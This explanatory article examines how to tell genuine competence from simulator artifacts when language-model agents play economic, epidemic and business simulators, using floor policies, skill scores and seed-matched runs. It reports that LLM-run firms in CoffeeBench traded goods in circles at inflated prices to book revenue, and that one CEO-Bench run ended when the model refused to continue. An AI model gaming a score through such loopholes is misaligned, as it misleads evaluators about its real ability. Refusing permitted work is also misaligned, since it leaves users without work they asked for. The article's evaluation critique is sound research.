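# Do language-model agents score well on economic and policy simulators through competence or through artifacts of the simulator?

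## Economic and policy simulators and what a score in them can mean

An economic or policy simulator is a program that takes an agent's decision each period, advances a modelled economy, epidemic or firm, and returns new observations and a score. The agent can be a person, a fixed formula or a numerical controller that learns by trial and error. Researchers now also use large language models as agents, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, which are trained on very large amounts of text to generate text. The model reads a description of the situation, writes its decision in a prescribed format and receives a description of the new situation. This repeats for dozens or hundreds of rounds.

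Many people read the resulting scores as evidence of long-horizon judgement, because the tasks resemble work that requires it, such as setting an interest rate, closing a city's restaurants, or keeping a company solvent for 500 days. They attribute the scores to competence, meaning the ability to infer the state and workings of an economy from observations and to act well on those inferences, including when the workings change. But a high score alone does not distinguish competence from an artifact, which is a feature of the simulator or its scoring that raises the score but does not hold in the situation being simulated.

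### One period of play

Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026), in *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, built a simulator small enough to follow by hand. The agent runs on GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, and plays Jennifer, the elected mayor of a city of one million people during an epidemic. Every seven days, the program sends the agent a prompt with the past week's average daily reported cases, the restriction the agent last imposed, and five past weeks drawn at random from its own record, with recent weeks more likely to be drawn. The prompt also instructs the agent to care about both public health and economic activity, and to keep the city open when feasible.

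The agent replies with four things: a forecast of next week's cases if the city opened fully, a restriction level G between 0 (everything open) and 1 (full closure), a forecast of cases under that level, and a short justification. Only G affects what happens next. The program takes it and runs seven days of an SEIR model, a standard epidemic model that sorts the population into susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered people and moves them from one group to the next. New infections on a given day equal β·S·I/N, where S and I count the susceptible and the infectious, N is the population and β is the transmission rate. Policy enters through β:

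β = β₀ · b · (1 − αG) · ε

Here β₀ = 0.2 per day is the transmission rate when nobody reacts, and α = 0.8 sets how strongly restrictions reduce transmission. The factor b represents voluntary caution. It equals 1 in the simpler of the two versions and falls as cases rise in the other. The factor ε is daily noise between 0.5 and 1.5. People stay infectious for ten days, so early in the simpler version one case leads to about 0.2 × 10 = 2 others in an open city and to 0.4 others under full closure. At that stage, the outbreak shrinks if G is above the break-even level of 0.625.

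After 365 days, Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan compute total cases, forecast error and the average reduction in transmission. Economic cost appears in the instructions but in none of these three measures, so closures carry no penalty. A mayor who shut the city at the first opportunity and never reopened it would do very well on total cases.

The state is everything the program needs to compute the next day, which in this example is the number of people in each of the four groups. The observation is the part of the state that the agent sees, here reported cases. The action is G. Parameters are the fixed numbers in the equations, such as β₀ and α, and they are called hidden parameters when the agent can learn them only through their effects. The seed is the number that fixes the program's random draws, so the same seed always produces the same noise. The event tape is the sequence the seed produces,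 which is complete before any agent acts. The horizon is the length of the run, here a year, or about 47 decisions because the mayor starts deciding in week 6.

Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, write the same loop in two lines:

x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t), ε(t); θ)

o(t+1) = H(x(t+1))

The function F computes the next state from the current state x, the action u, the shock ε and the parameters θ. The function H then selects the observation o that the agent reads.

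The score also depends on two things outside these equations, the language model's random sampling and the prompt. The simulator's seed doesn't control how the model samples words, so two runs with the same seed can diverge. When Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan added one paragraph about epidemic feedback loops to the mayor's instructions, total cases in the simpler version fell by about a third. They had written the paragraph to match the feedbacks active in each version, so it partly described the simulator. Without that paragraph, averaging the decisions of ten copies of the agent raised total cases by about a third.

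### The main kinds of simulator

Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, a standard tool of macroeconomics, derive the paths of output, inflation and interest rates from the decisions of households, firms and a government under random shocks. Dubey and colleagues connected a small language model to six DSGE simulators. At each turn the agent picks a policy lever, usually monetary or fiscal, and how far to move it up or down within set bounds. The loss is a weighted sum of squared deviations of variables such as inflation and output from their targets. The tables for the main comparison still contain placeholders, so the work is a design without a main result yet. They do report a check with hand-picked actions that is relevant to any score of this type. In a simulated recession, a small rate cut, the textbook response, raised the loss from 216 to 219, and a cut ten times as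 large raised it to 248. They attribute such reversals to the score's short horizon, which can penalise a move whose benefit comes later.

Tax and pension simulators model many different households. In Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), *LLM Economist*, a language model acts as tax planner for 100 workers whose skills follow US census data. The planner receives histograms of incomes and of workers' utility (a number for how well off each worker is), recent values of social welfare, and the best tax schedule so far. It can change the rate in each of seven brackets by up to 20 points. Social welfare is the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by the worker's pre-tax income, so a gain to a poor worker counts for more. The simulator's design affects this score considerably. The planner reached 62 percent of the best attainable welfare with tax years of 8 steps and 90 percent with tax years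 of 128 steps, because the longer years gave workers time to adjust before the next change. The runs with short tax years were also shorter overall (310 steps against 6,000), so run length may account for part of the difference.

*EconGym* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers more of the government. It simulates up to 10,000 households and has three public roles: a fiscal authority that sets taxes and spending, a central bank that sets the interest rate and banks' reserve requirements, and a pension authority that sets the retirement age and contributions. All three receive the same kind of aggregate data, including public debt, wages, prices, output and the income distribution. A user can fill each role with a language model, a trained controller, a formula from the economics literature or a replay of historical policy.

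An epidemic simulator is also an economic one when it includes the economic losses from closures. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL* (2025) describes an agent that tries to reduce infections, deaths and economic disruption, and produces a range of trade-offs among them rather than a single best policy. That agent is a numerical controller and doesn't use a language model. *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (2026) puts language models in charge of US states and compares them with random policies, expert policies and the policies the states actually followed. *EpiWorld* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) replaces the SEIR equations with a neural network that learns from COVID-19 and influenza records how regional outbreaks respond to interventions. The agent can test a policy on this network before committing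 to it.

In a business simulator the agent runs a firm. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gives it a fictional software company to run for 500 days, starting with a million dollars and no customers. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates contracts through 34 programming tools. It can also query a database of 19 tables, but it cannot see customers' satisfaction or willingness to pay. *EcoGym* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2026), which is unrelated to EconGym, has three smaller simulations: a vending business, a freelancer's working life and a content platform. The agent is not given the equations behind any of them, so in the vending business, for example, it has to discover the seasonal pattern of demand and customers' sensitivity to price by trading. No model ranked first in all three.

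Business simulators belong in the evidence because they have the same structure as the policy simulators: the agent sees only part of the state, its actions have delayed effects, shocks are random, and the score builds up over a long horizon. Managing a firm's cash well does not, however, show that an agent could run a central bank. Business simulators also have better controls than the policy simulators. In *CEO Arena*, Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026) put eight firms run by language models into one market, then reran the market with a fixed rule in place of one firm, in the same seat and on the same seed. On one seed, they also tried a replacement that never changed its opening policies. *MerchantBench* (2026), which simulates an online shop for 365 days, includes a rule-based operator and three human participants for comparison. By contrast, Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan compare their mayor only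 with other versions of the same mayor.

*Business Arena* (2026) describes a tension between realism and ease of evaluation: real markets contain hidden state, shifting conditions and no single correct path, while a simplified market is easier to evaluate but lacks much of what makes business hard. Simulated governments face the same tension and are also harder to score, because measuring a nation's welfare is controversial in a way that counting a firm's cash is not.

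| Simulator | Time between decisions | Length of run | What the agent sets | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan | one week | 365 days | restriction level from 0 to 1 | total cases, forecast error, reduction in transmission |
| Dubey and colleagues | one quarter | four decisions | a policy lever and its size | squared deviations from targets |
| Karten and colleagues | 128 steps (one tax year) | 3,000 steps | rates in seven tax brackets | welfare, with more weight on low incomes |
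| Chen and colleagues | one week | 500 days | prices, advertising, research, contracts | cash at the end |
| Yan and colleagues | one week | 500 days | prices, stock, budgets, bids | final cash and stock, less starting value |

### Playing the government and playing the households

Macroeconomic simulations first used language models to play members of the public. In *EconAgent* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 plays 100 households. Each month, the model receives a prompt with a household's age, job, wage and savings and the state of the market. It returns two numbers between 0 and 1 for the household's inclination to work and the share of its wealth it wants to spend. Wages and prices then rise if goods are in short supply and fall if unsold goods accumulate.

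Nobody in that economy makes policy decisions. Income tax follows the 2018 US federal schedule. The interest rate follows a Taylor rule, a formula common in central-bank models. The formula starts from 3 percent, adds half the amount by which inflation exceeds 2 percent, subtracts half the amount by which unemployment exceeds 4 percent, and sets the rate to zero if the result is negative. With inflation and unemployment both at 4 percent, the interest rate is 4 percent.

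Li and colleagues judged the outcome by its realism. Inflation stayed within 5 percentage points of zero after the third year and unemployment mostly between 2 and 12 percent, while simulations with older kinds of household produced much larger swings. They also looked for two textbook regularities, the Phillips curve (wages rise faster when unemployment is low) and Okun's law (output grows more slowly when unemployment rises). These tests show whether a model imitates households plausibly, but not whether it could set the interest rate, which is the kind of ability at issue in policy scores. In *SimCity* (2025), a later simulation with many agents, the central bank still follows a modified Taylor rule.

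Some simulators use language models both as the agent being scored and as the people it acts on. In the simulator by Karten and colleagues, the tax planner and the workers it governs all run on the same small Llama model. The welfare score therefore measures how well the planner governs workers as Llama simulates them, and a flaw in that simulation would directly affect the score.

### A one-equation economy

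The difference between a good score and a competent agent is easiest to see in an economy with a single variable. Let x(t) be the deviation of inflation from its target in period t, in percentage points, and let u(t) be the policy, positive for stimulus and negative for restraint. The economy moves by

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + ε(t)

The parameter a is persistence, the share of today's deviation that carries over into the next period if the policymaker does nothing. The parameter b is the strength of policy, the change in next period's inflation from one unit of stimulus. The shock ε(t) is random noise with mean zero and variance s², independent across periods, and it arrives after the policymaker has acted. The score is the average of x² over the run, and lower is better. This is the squared-deviation loss of Dubey and colleagues with one target and no penalty for acting.

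Suppose the policymaker follows the rule u(t) = −k·x(t), where k is how hard policy leans against a deviation. Write V for the long-run average of x². Then:

x(t+1) = (a − bk)·x(t) + ε(t)

V = (a − bk)²·V + s², and so V = s² / (1 − (a − bk)²)

The first line substitutes the rule into the equation for the economy. The second squares both sides and takes averages. The cross term vanishes because the shock averages zero whatever the value of x(t). V appears on both sides because, in the long run, the average squared deviation is the same from one period to the next. The formula holds only if |a − bk| is below 1. Otherwise deviations do not die out, and their average square grows without limit.

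With a = 0.9, b = 0.5 and s² = 1, the formula gives:

| Response k | a − bk | Long-run mean of x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no action) | 0.9 | 5.26 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.19 |
| 1.8 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 1.56 |
| 3.6 | −0.9 | 5.26 |
| 4 | −1.1 | no limit |

The best response is k = a/b = 1.8, which cancels the whole carry-over and leaves only the variance of the shock, which no policymaker could have foreseen. A policymaker who reacts twice as strongly, at k = 3.6, does as badly as one who never acts.

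Once two agents both play k = 1.8, their scores on the same event tape are identical, even if one worked out a and b from the first stretch of data and the other found them in a configuration file. Only the first has shown any grasp of the economy or has a method for finding the right response again if b changes. The score also depends on how hard the economy is to govern. If a were 0.3, doing nothing would score 1.10 against a best possible 1.00, and almost any gentle policy would look excellent.

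### Four claims that rest on one number

A score can support the narrow claim that the agent controls this simulator well. In the one-equation economy, this means keeping the average of x² low at these values of a and b. With enough runs, the score establishes that claim regardless of how the agent arrived at its policy.

A larger claim is that the agent adapted to unknown parameters, meaning that it did not know a and b, learned them from what it observed, and acted on what it learned. Evidence for this claim has to include something about what information the agent had. *EcoGym* and *CEO-Bench* withhold the relevant numbers by design, and Chen and colleagues also measure whether agents found one of them. Each customer group responds best to one of several advertising channels, so random spending would put 20 percent of the budget in the best channel. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 did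 better than that, and three weaker models did worse.

Transfer to other models is the claim that the agent would also do well in models with different equations. Economists disagree about which model of the economy is right, so a policy that works in only one of them is of limited use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a test of this kind by Hinterlang and Taenzer (2024). They trained a central-bank controller, again without a language model, on a simulated US economy fitted to data from 1987 to 2007, where it cut the bank's loss by more than 35 percent relative to common Taylor-type rules. They then ran the learned rules in eleven other DSGE models and found that inflation and output varied less than under the Taylor rules. The second result is stronger evidence for the learned rules, because the first was measured in the same economy the controller was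 trained on.

The last claim is that an agent would be useful in a real economy, and no simulator score can establish that by itself. One reason is that real households and firms change their behaviour when policy changes, an objection economists call the Lucas critique. In the one-equation economy, a and b would then shift with the policymaker's choice of k. Dubey and colleagues write that a result from their simulators depends on the equations and calibration and is not a recommendation for any real government or central bank. Memon and colleagues offer their epidemic agent as support for health authorities, with experts approving each recommendation. Readers tend to miss such caveats when a score is quoted without its paper.

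### Rival explanations of a high score

Six explanations compete with competence, and more than one can be true of the same run:

- The environment is forgiving: the economy returns to its target largely unaided, so most policies score well.
- The agent had luck: the seed brought mild shocks, or the published figure is the best of several runs.
- Information leaked: the prompt, a tool or a readable file gave away parameters or future shocks that the agent should have had to infer.
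- The model remembered: its training text included the historical episode or the textbook model, along with the right response.
- The agent found a loophole, an action that the simulator permits and rewards although it would fail or break the rules in reality, as when competing firms in Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026), *CoffeeBench*, sold goods back and forth at inflated prices so that both could book revenue.
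- Someone tuned the agent to one model: developers adjusted the prompt or the training until the score rose in this simulator, and the gain disappears in the next one.

All six presuppose that agents score well, which is disputed. None of the sixteen models in *CEO-Bench* ended with as much cash as a fixed rule, and five of the eight models in *CEO Arena* finished behind a fixed rule. Mi and colleagues report that an economy lasted 7 years when language models filled all three government roles, and 73 years when a Taylor rule was the only policymaker. The economy lasted 78 years when a language model ran only the central bank, alongside a tax formula and a trained pension controller.

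Memon and colleagues report the clearest result in favour of competence. Their agent lowered cumulative hospitalisations by about 16 percent on average across six language models, and by up to 59 percent, and it outperformed trained controllers and optimal-control methods. The avoided hospitalisations are predictions of a fitted model, since nobody can rerun an epidemic under a different policy.

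## Comparing the agent with no action, random action and simple rules

A forgiving environment is the easiest of the six rival explanations to check, because the check doesn't involve the language model. The evaluator runs a policy with little or no intelligence through the same simulator and records its score. This is called a floor policy, because it shows what score is possible without competence. The four common floor policies are no action, random action, the best constant action and a simple feedback rule.

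### What each floor policy rules out

In the one-equation economy, no action means u(t) = 0 in every period. If an agent scores about the same as this policy, the economy recovers on its own and the agent's score is not evidence of judgement. The meaning of no action depends on the simulator. For a central bank, it means holding the interest rate where it started, and for a mayor, it means leaving the city open. A firm that does nothing still pays its fixed costs, so it loses money every day.

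A random policy draws each decision from the actions the simulator accepts. If it scores well, almost anything works. The draws should include only valid actions, because otherwise the policy loses points for malformed commands and the floor is too low. In the one-equation economy, random action is worse than no action. If u(t) has mean zero and variance r² and ignores the state of the economy, it only adds noise:

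V = (s² + b²r²) / (1 − a²)

With a = 0.9, b = 0.5 and both variances equal to 1, the long-run mean of x² is 6.58 under random action and 5.26 under no action. In a business simulator, random action can instead do better than no action, because a firm that never buys stock or sets a price has nothing to sell. Both baselines are therefore worth running.

The best constant action takes a small search. The evaluator tries many fixed settings, holds each one for the whole run and keeps the one with the best score. If the agent does no better, the task doesn't require reading the state of the economy. This floor matters most when the economy has a standing problem that one setting can fix. Suppose a constant inflationary pressure d acts on the one-equation economy:

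x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + d + ε(t)

With a = 0.9 and d = 0.5, inflation under no action settles at an average of d/(1 − a) = 5 points above target, and the mean of x² is 5² + 5.26 = 30.26. A constant restraint of u = −d/b = −1 cancels the pressure and reduces the loss to 5.26. An agent with that loss would seem impressive compared with 30.26, but a policymaker who never looked at the inflation figures could match it. Permanent full closure is the same kind of policy in Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan's epidemic simulator, where the score doesn't penalize closures.

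A simple feedback rule responds to the state with a fixed formula, such as u(t) = −k·x(t) or the Taylor rule. If it matches the agent, the task requires some response to events but doesn't require a language model. Agents often fail to beat such a rule. For example, Mi and colleagues found that the Taylor rule alone kept the economy going about ten times as long as language models in all three government roles did.

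Feedback rules with an intercept (u = c − k·x) include every constant action, including doing nothing, as the case k = 0. A thorough search over these rules therefore gives the highest floor of the four, apart from differences due to chance. The weaker floors still help explain a good score. If doing nothing already scores well, the environment is too easy, whereas if only the tuned feedback rule scores well, the environment is demanding but a formula can handle it.

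### The skill score

The scale for an agent's score runs from a floor up to the score of a reference policy. The reference can be a skilled human or a policy optimised numerically for the simulator. An optimiser usually uses equations or parameters that the agent cannot see, so even an agent with perfect judgement might not reach its score. A fair oracle avoids this problem because it receives only the agent's observations.

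Without a baseline such as no action, evaluators often report how close the agent came to the optimum as a percentage, which can be misleading. In the one-equation economy with a = 0.2 and s² = 1, doing nothing gives a loss of 1/(1 − 0.04) = 1.04, against an optimum of 1, so it scores 96 percent. When a = 0.9, doing nothing gives a loss of 5.26 and scores 19 percent.

The skill score corrects for this by measuring how much of the distance between floor and reference the agent has covered:

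skill = (floor loss − agent loss) / (floor loss − reference loss)

For scores where higher is better, such as cash, the order of each subtraction is reversed. A skill of 0 means the agent did as well as the floor policy, 1 means it did as well as the reference, and a negative value means it did worse than the floor. The table shows the skill of several feedback rules, with b = 0.5 and no action as the floor.

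| Response k | Loss, a = 0.2 | Percent of optimum | Skill | Loss, a = 0.9 | Percent of optimum | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no action) | 1.04 | 96 | 0 | 5.26 | 19 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.01 | 99 | 0.76 | 2.78 | 36 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 91 | −1.37 | 1.19 | 84 | 0.96 |
| best (0.4 or 1.8) | 1.00 | 100 | 1 | 1.00 | 100 | 1 |

The two measures differ most for the k = 1 rule. It looks good in both economies when scored by percentage of optimum (91 and 84). When scored by skill, it is nearly perfect in the persistent economy but harmful in the forgiving one, where it overreacts to deviations that would have died out on their own.

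The skill score depends on the choice of floor. In the economy with standing inflationary pressure, the constant restraint scores (30.26 − 5.26)/(30.26 − 1) = 0.85 if the floor is no action, but 0 if the floor is the best constant action. The score is also unreliable when the floor and reference losses are close, because the formula then divides by a small number. At a = 0.2 the losses differ by only 0.04, while the average of x² over 100 periods with normally distributed shocks has a standard deviation across runs of about 0.14, even under the best policy. A skill score from one such run is therefore mostly noise if the agent and the floor policy face different shocks. Evaluators should report the raw losses alongside the skill score.

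### CEO-Bench and its rule

CEO-Bench, the 500-day simulation of a software company, shows how much an agent's apparent success can depend on the baseline it is compared with. The company starts with a million dollars, and the run ends in bankruptcy if its balance falls below zero.

The difficulty comes from customers whose preferences the agent cannot observe. The simulator has 26 customer groups, some of which the agent discovers only by paying for market research. Each customer has a private budget and a minimum acceptable quality that rises with the price. At each monthly billing date, the customer picks the plan that exceeds this minimum by the most, or cancels if none reaches it. Outages, unresolved support requests and in-app advertising lower the quality the customer perceives. Competitors raise customers' expectations at irregular intervals, and data on the business cycle arrive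 late. The agent pays costs daily but receives revenue only on billing dates, so it has to spend well before it knows whether the spending worked. In GPT-5.5's best run, cash fell to about $430,000 by day 30 and ended above $21 million.

Chen and colleagues ran each model three times on one seed, number 42, and ranked models by their best run. An early version of their paper covers ten models:

| Policy | Final cash in best run | Mean days survived |
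|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.8 million | 500 |
| GPT-5.5 | $21.3 million | 334 |
| Fixed rule | $15.8 million | 500 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $390,000 | 500 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $98,000 | 343 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $70,000 | 282 |
| Five other models | bankrupt | 28 to 215 |

The fixed rule doesn't call a language model. It sets prices once and sells to a single group of individual customers. Each day it spends $6,000 on product development for that group, $200 on general development and, from day 20, $750 on advertising. It adjusts server capacity to recent use and stops optional spending when cash runs low. It never negotiates with business customers, reads social media or does market research.

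Chen and colleagues later added more models. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports that, of fourteen models, Claude Fable 5 led with $47.15 million and three finished above the rule's $15.76 million. The article adds that one Fable 5 run aborted when the model refused to continue, and that Opus 4.8 handled some requests in the other two runs.

The July 2026 revision of the paper reaches a different conclusion.

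| Account | Models tested | Above the starting million | Above the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 10 | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | the same two |
| The Decoder | 14 | Fable 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | the same three |
| July 2026 revision | 16 | Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.8 | none |

One possible explanation is that the rule improved. If the models' scores had stayed the same, the rule would have needed more than 47.15 million dollars to beat Fable 5, about three times the rule's earlier result. A wider search might find such a rule, since the first search tried only 24 configurations. But a better rule would not change the models' cash, and GPT-5.5, which had finished with 21.3 million, is no longer among the models above one million. Either GPT-5.5 was left out of the comparison, or something else changed, such as the simulator, the software around the models or the runs.

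Summarising the old runs differently would not explain it either. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt in two of its three runs, but its mean is still about 7.1 million, well above one million. Using medians would remove GPT-5.5 from the list, but also Opus 4.8, because, according to The Decoder, only Fable 5 finished above its starting capital more than once.

Even before the revision, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 beat the rule only when just their best runs were counted. If Opus 4.8 ended two of its three runs with a million dollars or less, its mean was at most 9.9 million, which is less than the rule earned. GPT-5.5 also earned less than the rule on average.

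The two accounts lead to opposite conclusions about whether a language model improves on a simple rule in this simulator. Three models beat the rule in one account, and none do in the other. In both accounts, three models finish above the starting balance. Anyone who claims that a model "beats the baseline" therefore needs to specify the rule's settings and the version of the simulator.

The top of the scale is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues estimate the highest attainable cash at about 2.2 billion dollars. They added up the revenue from all 26 groups at the highest prices those groups would accept, subtracted costs, and multiplied the result by 0.49 to allow for delays, negotiations and lost customers. They call this a rough estimate of headroom, and no policy has come near it. If the starting million dollars counts as 0 and this estimate as 1, Opus 4.8's best run has a skill of 0.012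 and the rule 0.007. This scale leaves a lot of room for improvement in principle, but it barely separates a model that multiplied its capital by 28 from one that lost everything. A skilled human's result would be a more informative reference.

### What the successful models did differently

Chen and colleagues found four differences in behaviour between the better models and the rest. The better models put more of their advertising money into the most effective channel for each customer group and made smaller errors when forecasting their cash four weeks ahead. In their notes, they mentioned competitors sooner after a competitor's first improvement and used the word "if" more often, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign of planning.

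The first two measures are fairly direct evidence of competence, because they compare the agent's beliefs or actions with a fact in the simulator. The forecast comparison uses only the first four weeks, when most of the companies were still solvent, so early failures don't distort it. The word counts are much weaker evidence, because a model can write "if" often without planning well, and a wordier model will tend to use any given word sooner and more often. All four measures are also correlations across a small number of models, and the better models may differ in many other ways.

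The rule earned more than most of the models without making forecasts, taking notes or reacting to competitors. A good score therefore did not require these abilities, though they may have helped some models.

Like the successful models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, the rule spent most of its development money on improvements for particular customer groups. The share was 97 percent for the rule (6,000 of 6,200 dollars a day) and almost 90 percent for those two models, compared with 10 percent for Kimi K2.6 and 43 percent for the remaining models. This pays off because, in the simulator's equations, competitors copy general improvements more readily than targeted ones. An agent that worked this out from its data showed competence within CEO-Bench. How well targeted development would pay off in a real software company depends on whether real competitors behave as they do in the simulator.

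The score also depends on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the simulator. The standard harness in CEO-Bench gives the model a terminal and clears its history at the start of each simulated week, leaving only the instructions and a file of the model's own notes. Chen and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, two commercial coding assistants. Both models acted much less often and earned less than in the standard harness. The July revision reports the same result for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Chen and colleagues suspect that the assistants' built-in instructions, written for software engineering, are responsible. The fixed rule has no harness, so changing the harness changes only the model's score. A model that scores below the floor in one harness might therefore score above it in a better one.

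The baseline score changes when the simulator changes. Chen and colleagues found that removing the competitor made the task much easier for the models. Removing it would presumably make the task easier for the simple rule too, so a higher score without the competitor is not evidence of greater skill until someone reruns the rule in that version.

### The objection that the designer's rule has inside knowledge

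A common objection to such comparisons is that the person who wrote the simulator also wrote the rule. The designer knows which levers matter and roughly where to set them, while the agent has to find out. In the one-equation economy with a = 0.9, a rule with k = 1 is a reasonable guess and gives a loss of 1.19. A designer who knows a and b will choose the optimum, k = 1.8. This rule has the same simple formula, but it is a privileged oracle, a policy built on information the agent lacks.

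How serious the objection is depends on how the designer tuned the rule, which seeds they used, and what hidden information they had access to. Chen and colleagues document all three for the early rule in CEO-Bench. They tried all 24 combinations of two price lists, two choices of customer group, three spending levels and two cash limits, ran each for the full 500 days on seed 42, and kept the best. The models faced the same seed but had only three attempts. Chen and colleagues did not use a second seed to check whether the winning configuration only suited the first.

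The rule also places its advertising in the most effective channel for its customer group, which it looks up in the simulator's own table. The models had to infer the best channel from sales records, and most of those in the early version did worse at this than random spending would have. The early rule therefore relied partly on information unavailable to the models. A fairer rule would try each channel for a few weeks and then keep the one that brought in the most customers. It would use only data available to the agent and would still need no language model.

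If an agent beats a rule built with information the agent lacked, its result is stronger than the raw comparison suggests. If it loses, the extra information may explain the loss, so the result doesn't establish that a simple rule would have been enough for someone in the agent's position. The remedy is to tune the rule on separate seeds, restrict it to the agent's observations and publish how many configurations the designer tried.

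CoffeeBench comes closer to this standard. In this simulated coffee trade, the model under test runs one of two roasting firms for 90 days, and another language model runs each of the other five firms. Sugiura and colleagues include two simple policies as a floor for the roaster's performance. The passive policy only waits. The rule-based policy sets prices from its own costs and observed market prices, buys beans within its cash and capacity limits, clears stock that is about to expire and builds up stock before an announced festival. It uses only information the agent can see. Its designers understood the game better than a newcomer would, but the models also received the simulation's rules in their instructions.

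| Roaster run by | Net income, mean of three runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 | $3,541 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 | $773 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 | $1,424 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $5,040 | $863 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3,559 | $583 |
| Rule-based policy | $3,163 | $3,475 |
| GLM-5.3 | $2,644 | $869 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $2,471 | $24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 | $1,021 |
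| Passive policy | −$2,806 | $0 |

All eight models did better than the passive firm, which did nothing. Even Gemini 3.8 Flash, which lost money, lost about 2,600 dollars less than that firm. Only Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra clearly beat the rule. The next three models beat it by 400 to 2,400 dollars, which is less than the standard deviation of the rule's results. The rule follows a fixed formula, but its income varies widely because its trading partners are language models that behave differently from run to run.

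Every model had higher revenue than the rule, but three made less profit. The rule kept 34 percent of its revenue after the cost of the goods, while those three kept between 8 and 23 percent. They sold more coffee, but at prices too close to what they had paid for it.

### Human players as a reference

MerchantBench, the simulated online shop, compares agents with human participants as well as with a rule. The best language-model configuration reached 27.3 percent of the human participants' mean result. This is evidence that the task leaves room for better judgement, because people did better in the same simulator. A low percentage of an optimum calculated from the simulator's equations might only mean that nobody could do well without access to the equations.

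The human mean comes from only three participants, so one more strong or weak player could shift it considerably. The 27.3 percent also doesn't take the floor into account. If a simple rule earned 20 percent of the human mean, the agent's skill would be (0.273 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.09, and the rule would achieve most of the agent's result without a language model. If the rule instead lost an amount equal to 20 percent of the human mean, the agent's skill would be 0.39.

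### What beating a floor leaves open

If an agent clearly beats all four floor policies, a forgiving environment does not explain its score, and the particular rules tested are not enough to match it. Other explanations remain possible. In the one-equation economy, for example, the agent that took its response from a configuration file has a skill of exactly 1.

A large margin over the floor can be suspicious. Floor policies don't search for loopholes, so an agent that finds one can score far higher. For example, if CoffeeBench scored revenue, two firms could outsell the rule through circular trades. Luck can also account for part of the margin when the agent and the floor policy face different shocks.

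## Running every policy on the same random seeds

In a seed-matched comparison, every policy runs on the same random seeds, and the evaluator judges the policies by the difference between them on each seed, so that luck with the shocks doesn't decide the result. Simulation researchers call this technique common random numbers. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) dates the technique to the 1950s.

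### The procedure

The evaluator fixes a list of seeds before seeing any results, then runs the agent and each baseline on all of them. For each seed, the evaluator subtracts the baseline's score from the agent's. The published result should give the mean of these differences, a 95 percent interval for that mean, and the number of seeds on which the agent won. Suppose an agent and a fixed rule score as follows, with higher being better:

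| Seed | Agent | Fixed rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 78 | 4 |
| 2 | 55 | 52 | 3 |
| 3 | 97 | 95 | 2 |
| 4 | 61 | 62 | −1 |
| 5 | 90 | 83 | 7 |
| Mean | 77 | 74 | 3 |

Both policies do badly on seed 2 and well on seed 3, so their scores vary a lot across seeds (standard deviations of 18 and 17). The difference between them on each seed varies much less (a standard deviation of 3). The 95 percent interval for the mean difference runs from −0.6 to 6.6. If the evaluator treated the same ten scores as unrelated runs, the interval would run from −23 to 29. The agent won on four of the five seeds, but even the narrower interval includes zero, so five seeds are too few to call the agent better.

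### How much matching saves

Let A and B be the scores of two policies on a randomly chosen seed, and let dA and dB be their deviations from their own means. The deviation of A − B from its mean is then dA − dB. Squaring it and taking averages over seeds gives the variance of the difference:

(dA − dB)² = dA² + dB² − 2·dA·dB

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

If two policies run on unrelated seeds, the covariance of their scores is zero, so the variance of the difference is the sum of their variances. Sharing seeds reduces that variance when the policies tend to do well and badly on the same seeds, because the covariance is then positive.

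Suppose two policies' scores each have a standard deviation of 10, and their correlation is 0.9 when both policies run on the same seeds. The variance of the difference between the scores is 100 + 100 = 200 with independent seeds, and 200 − 2 × (0.9 × 10 × 10) = 20 with the same seeds. The standard error of the mean difference over n runs per policy is √(variance/n), so a standard error of 1 requires 200 runs per policy with independent seeds but only 20 with the same seeds.

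*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) uses TaxAI, a simulated economy of 100 households in which a numerical controller learns to set taxes. On 22 shared seeds, Sharma compared controllers that could use a universal basic income with controllers that could not. The outcomes of the two kinds of controller had correlations between 0.68 and 0.99. When the controller's goal combined output and equality, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, by 0.039. This fall was clear only when Sharma analysed the runs as pairs, which gave an interval of −0.052 to −0.027 for the change. Treating the same runs as independent gave an interval of −0.097 to 0.018.

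That experiment also used the seed in training the controller, and Sharma suggests that sharing a seed led both versions to the same broad kind of tax policy. A language model is already trained before the experiment, so its scores may correlate much less with a baseline's.

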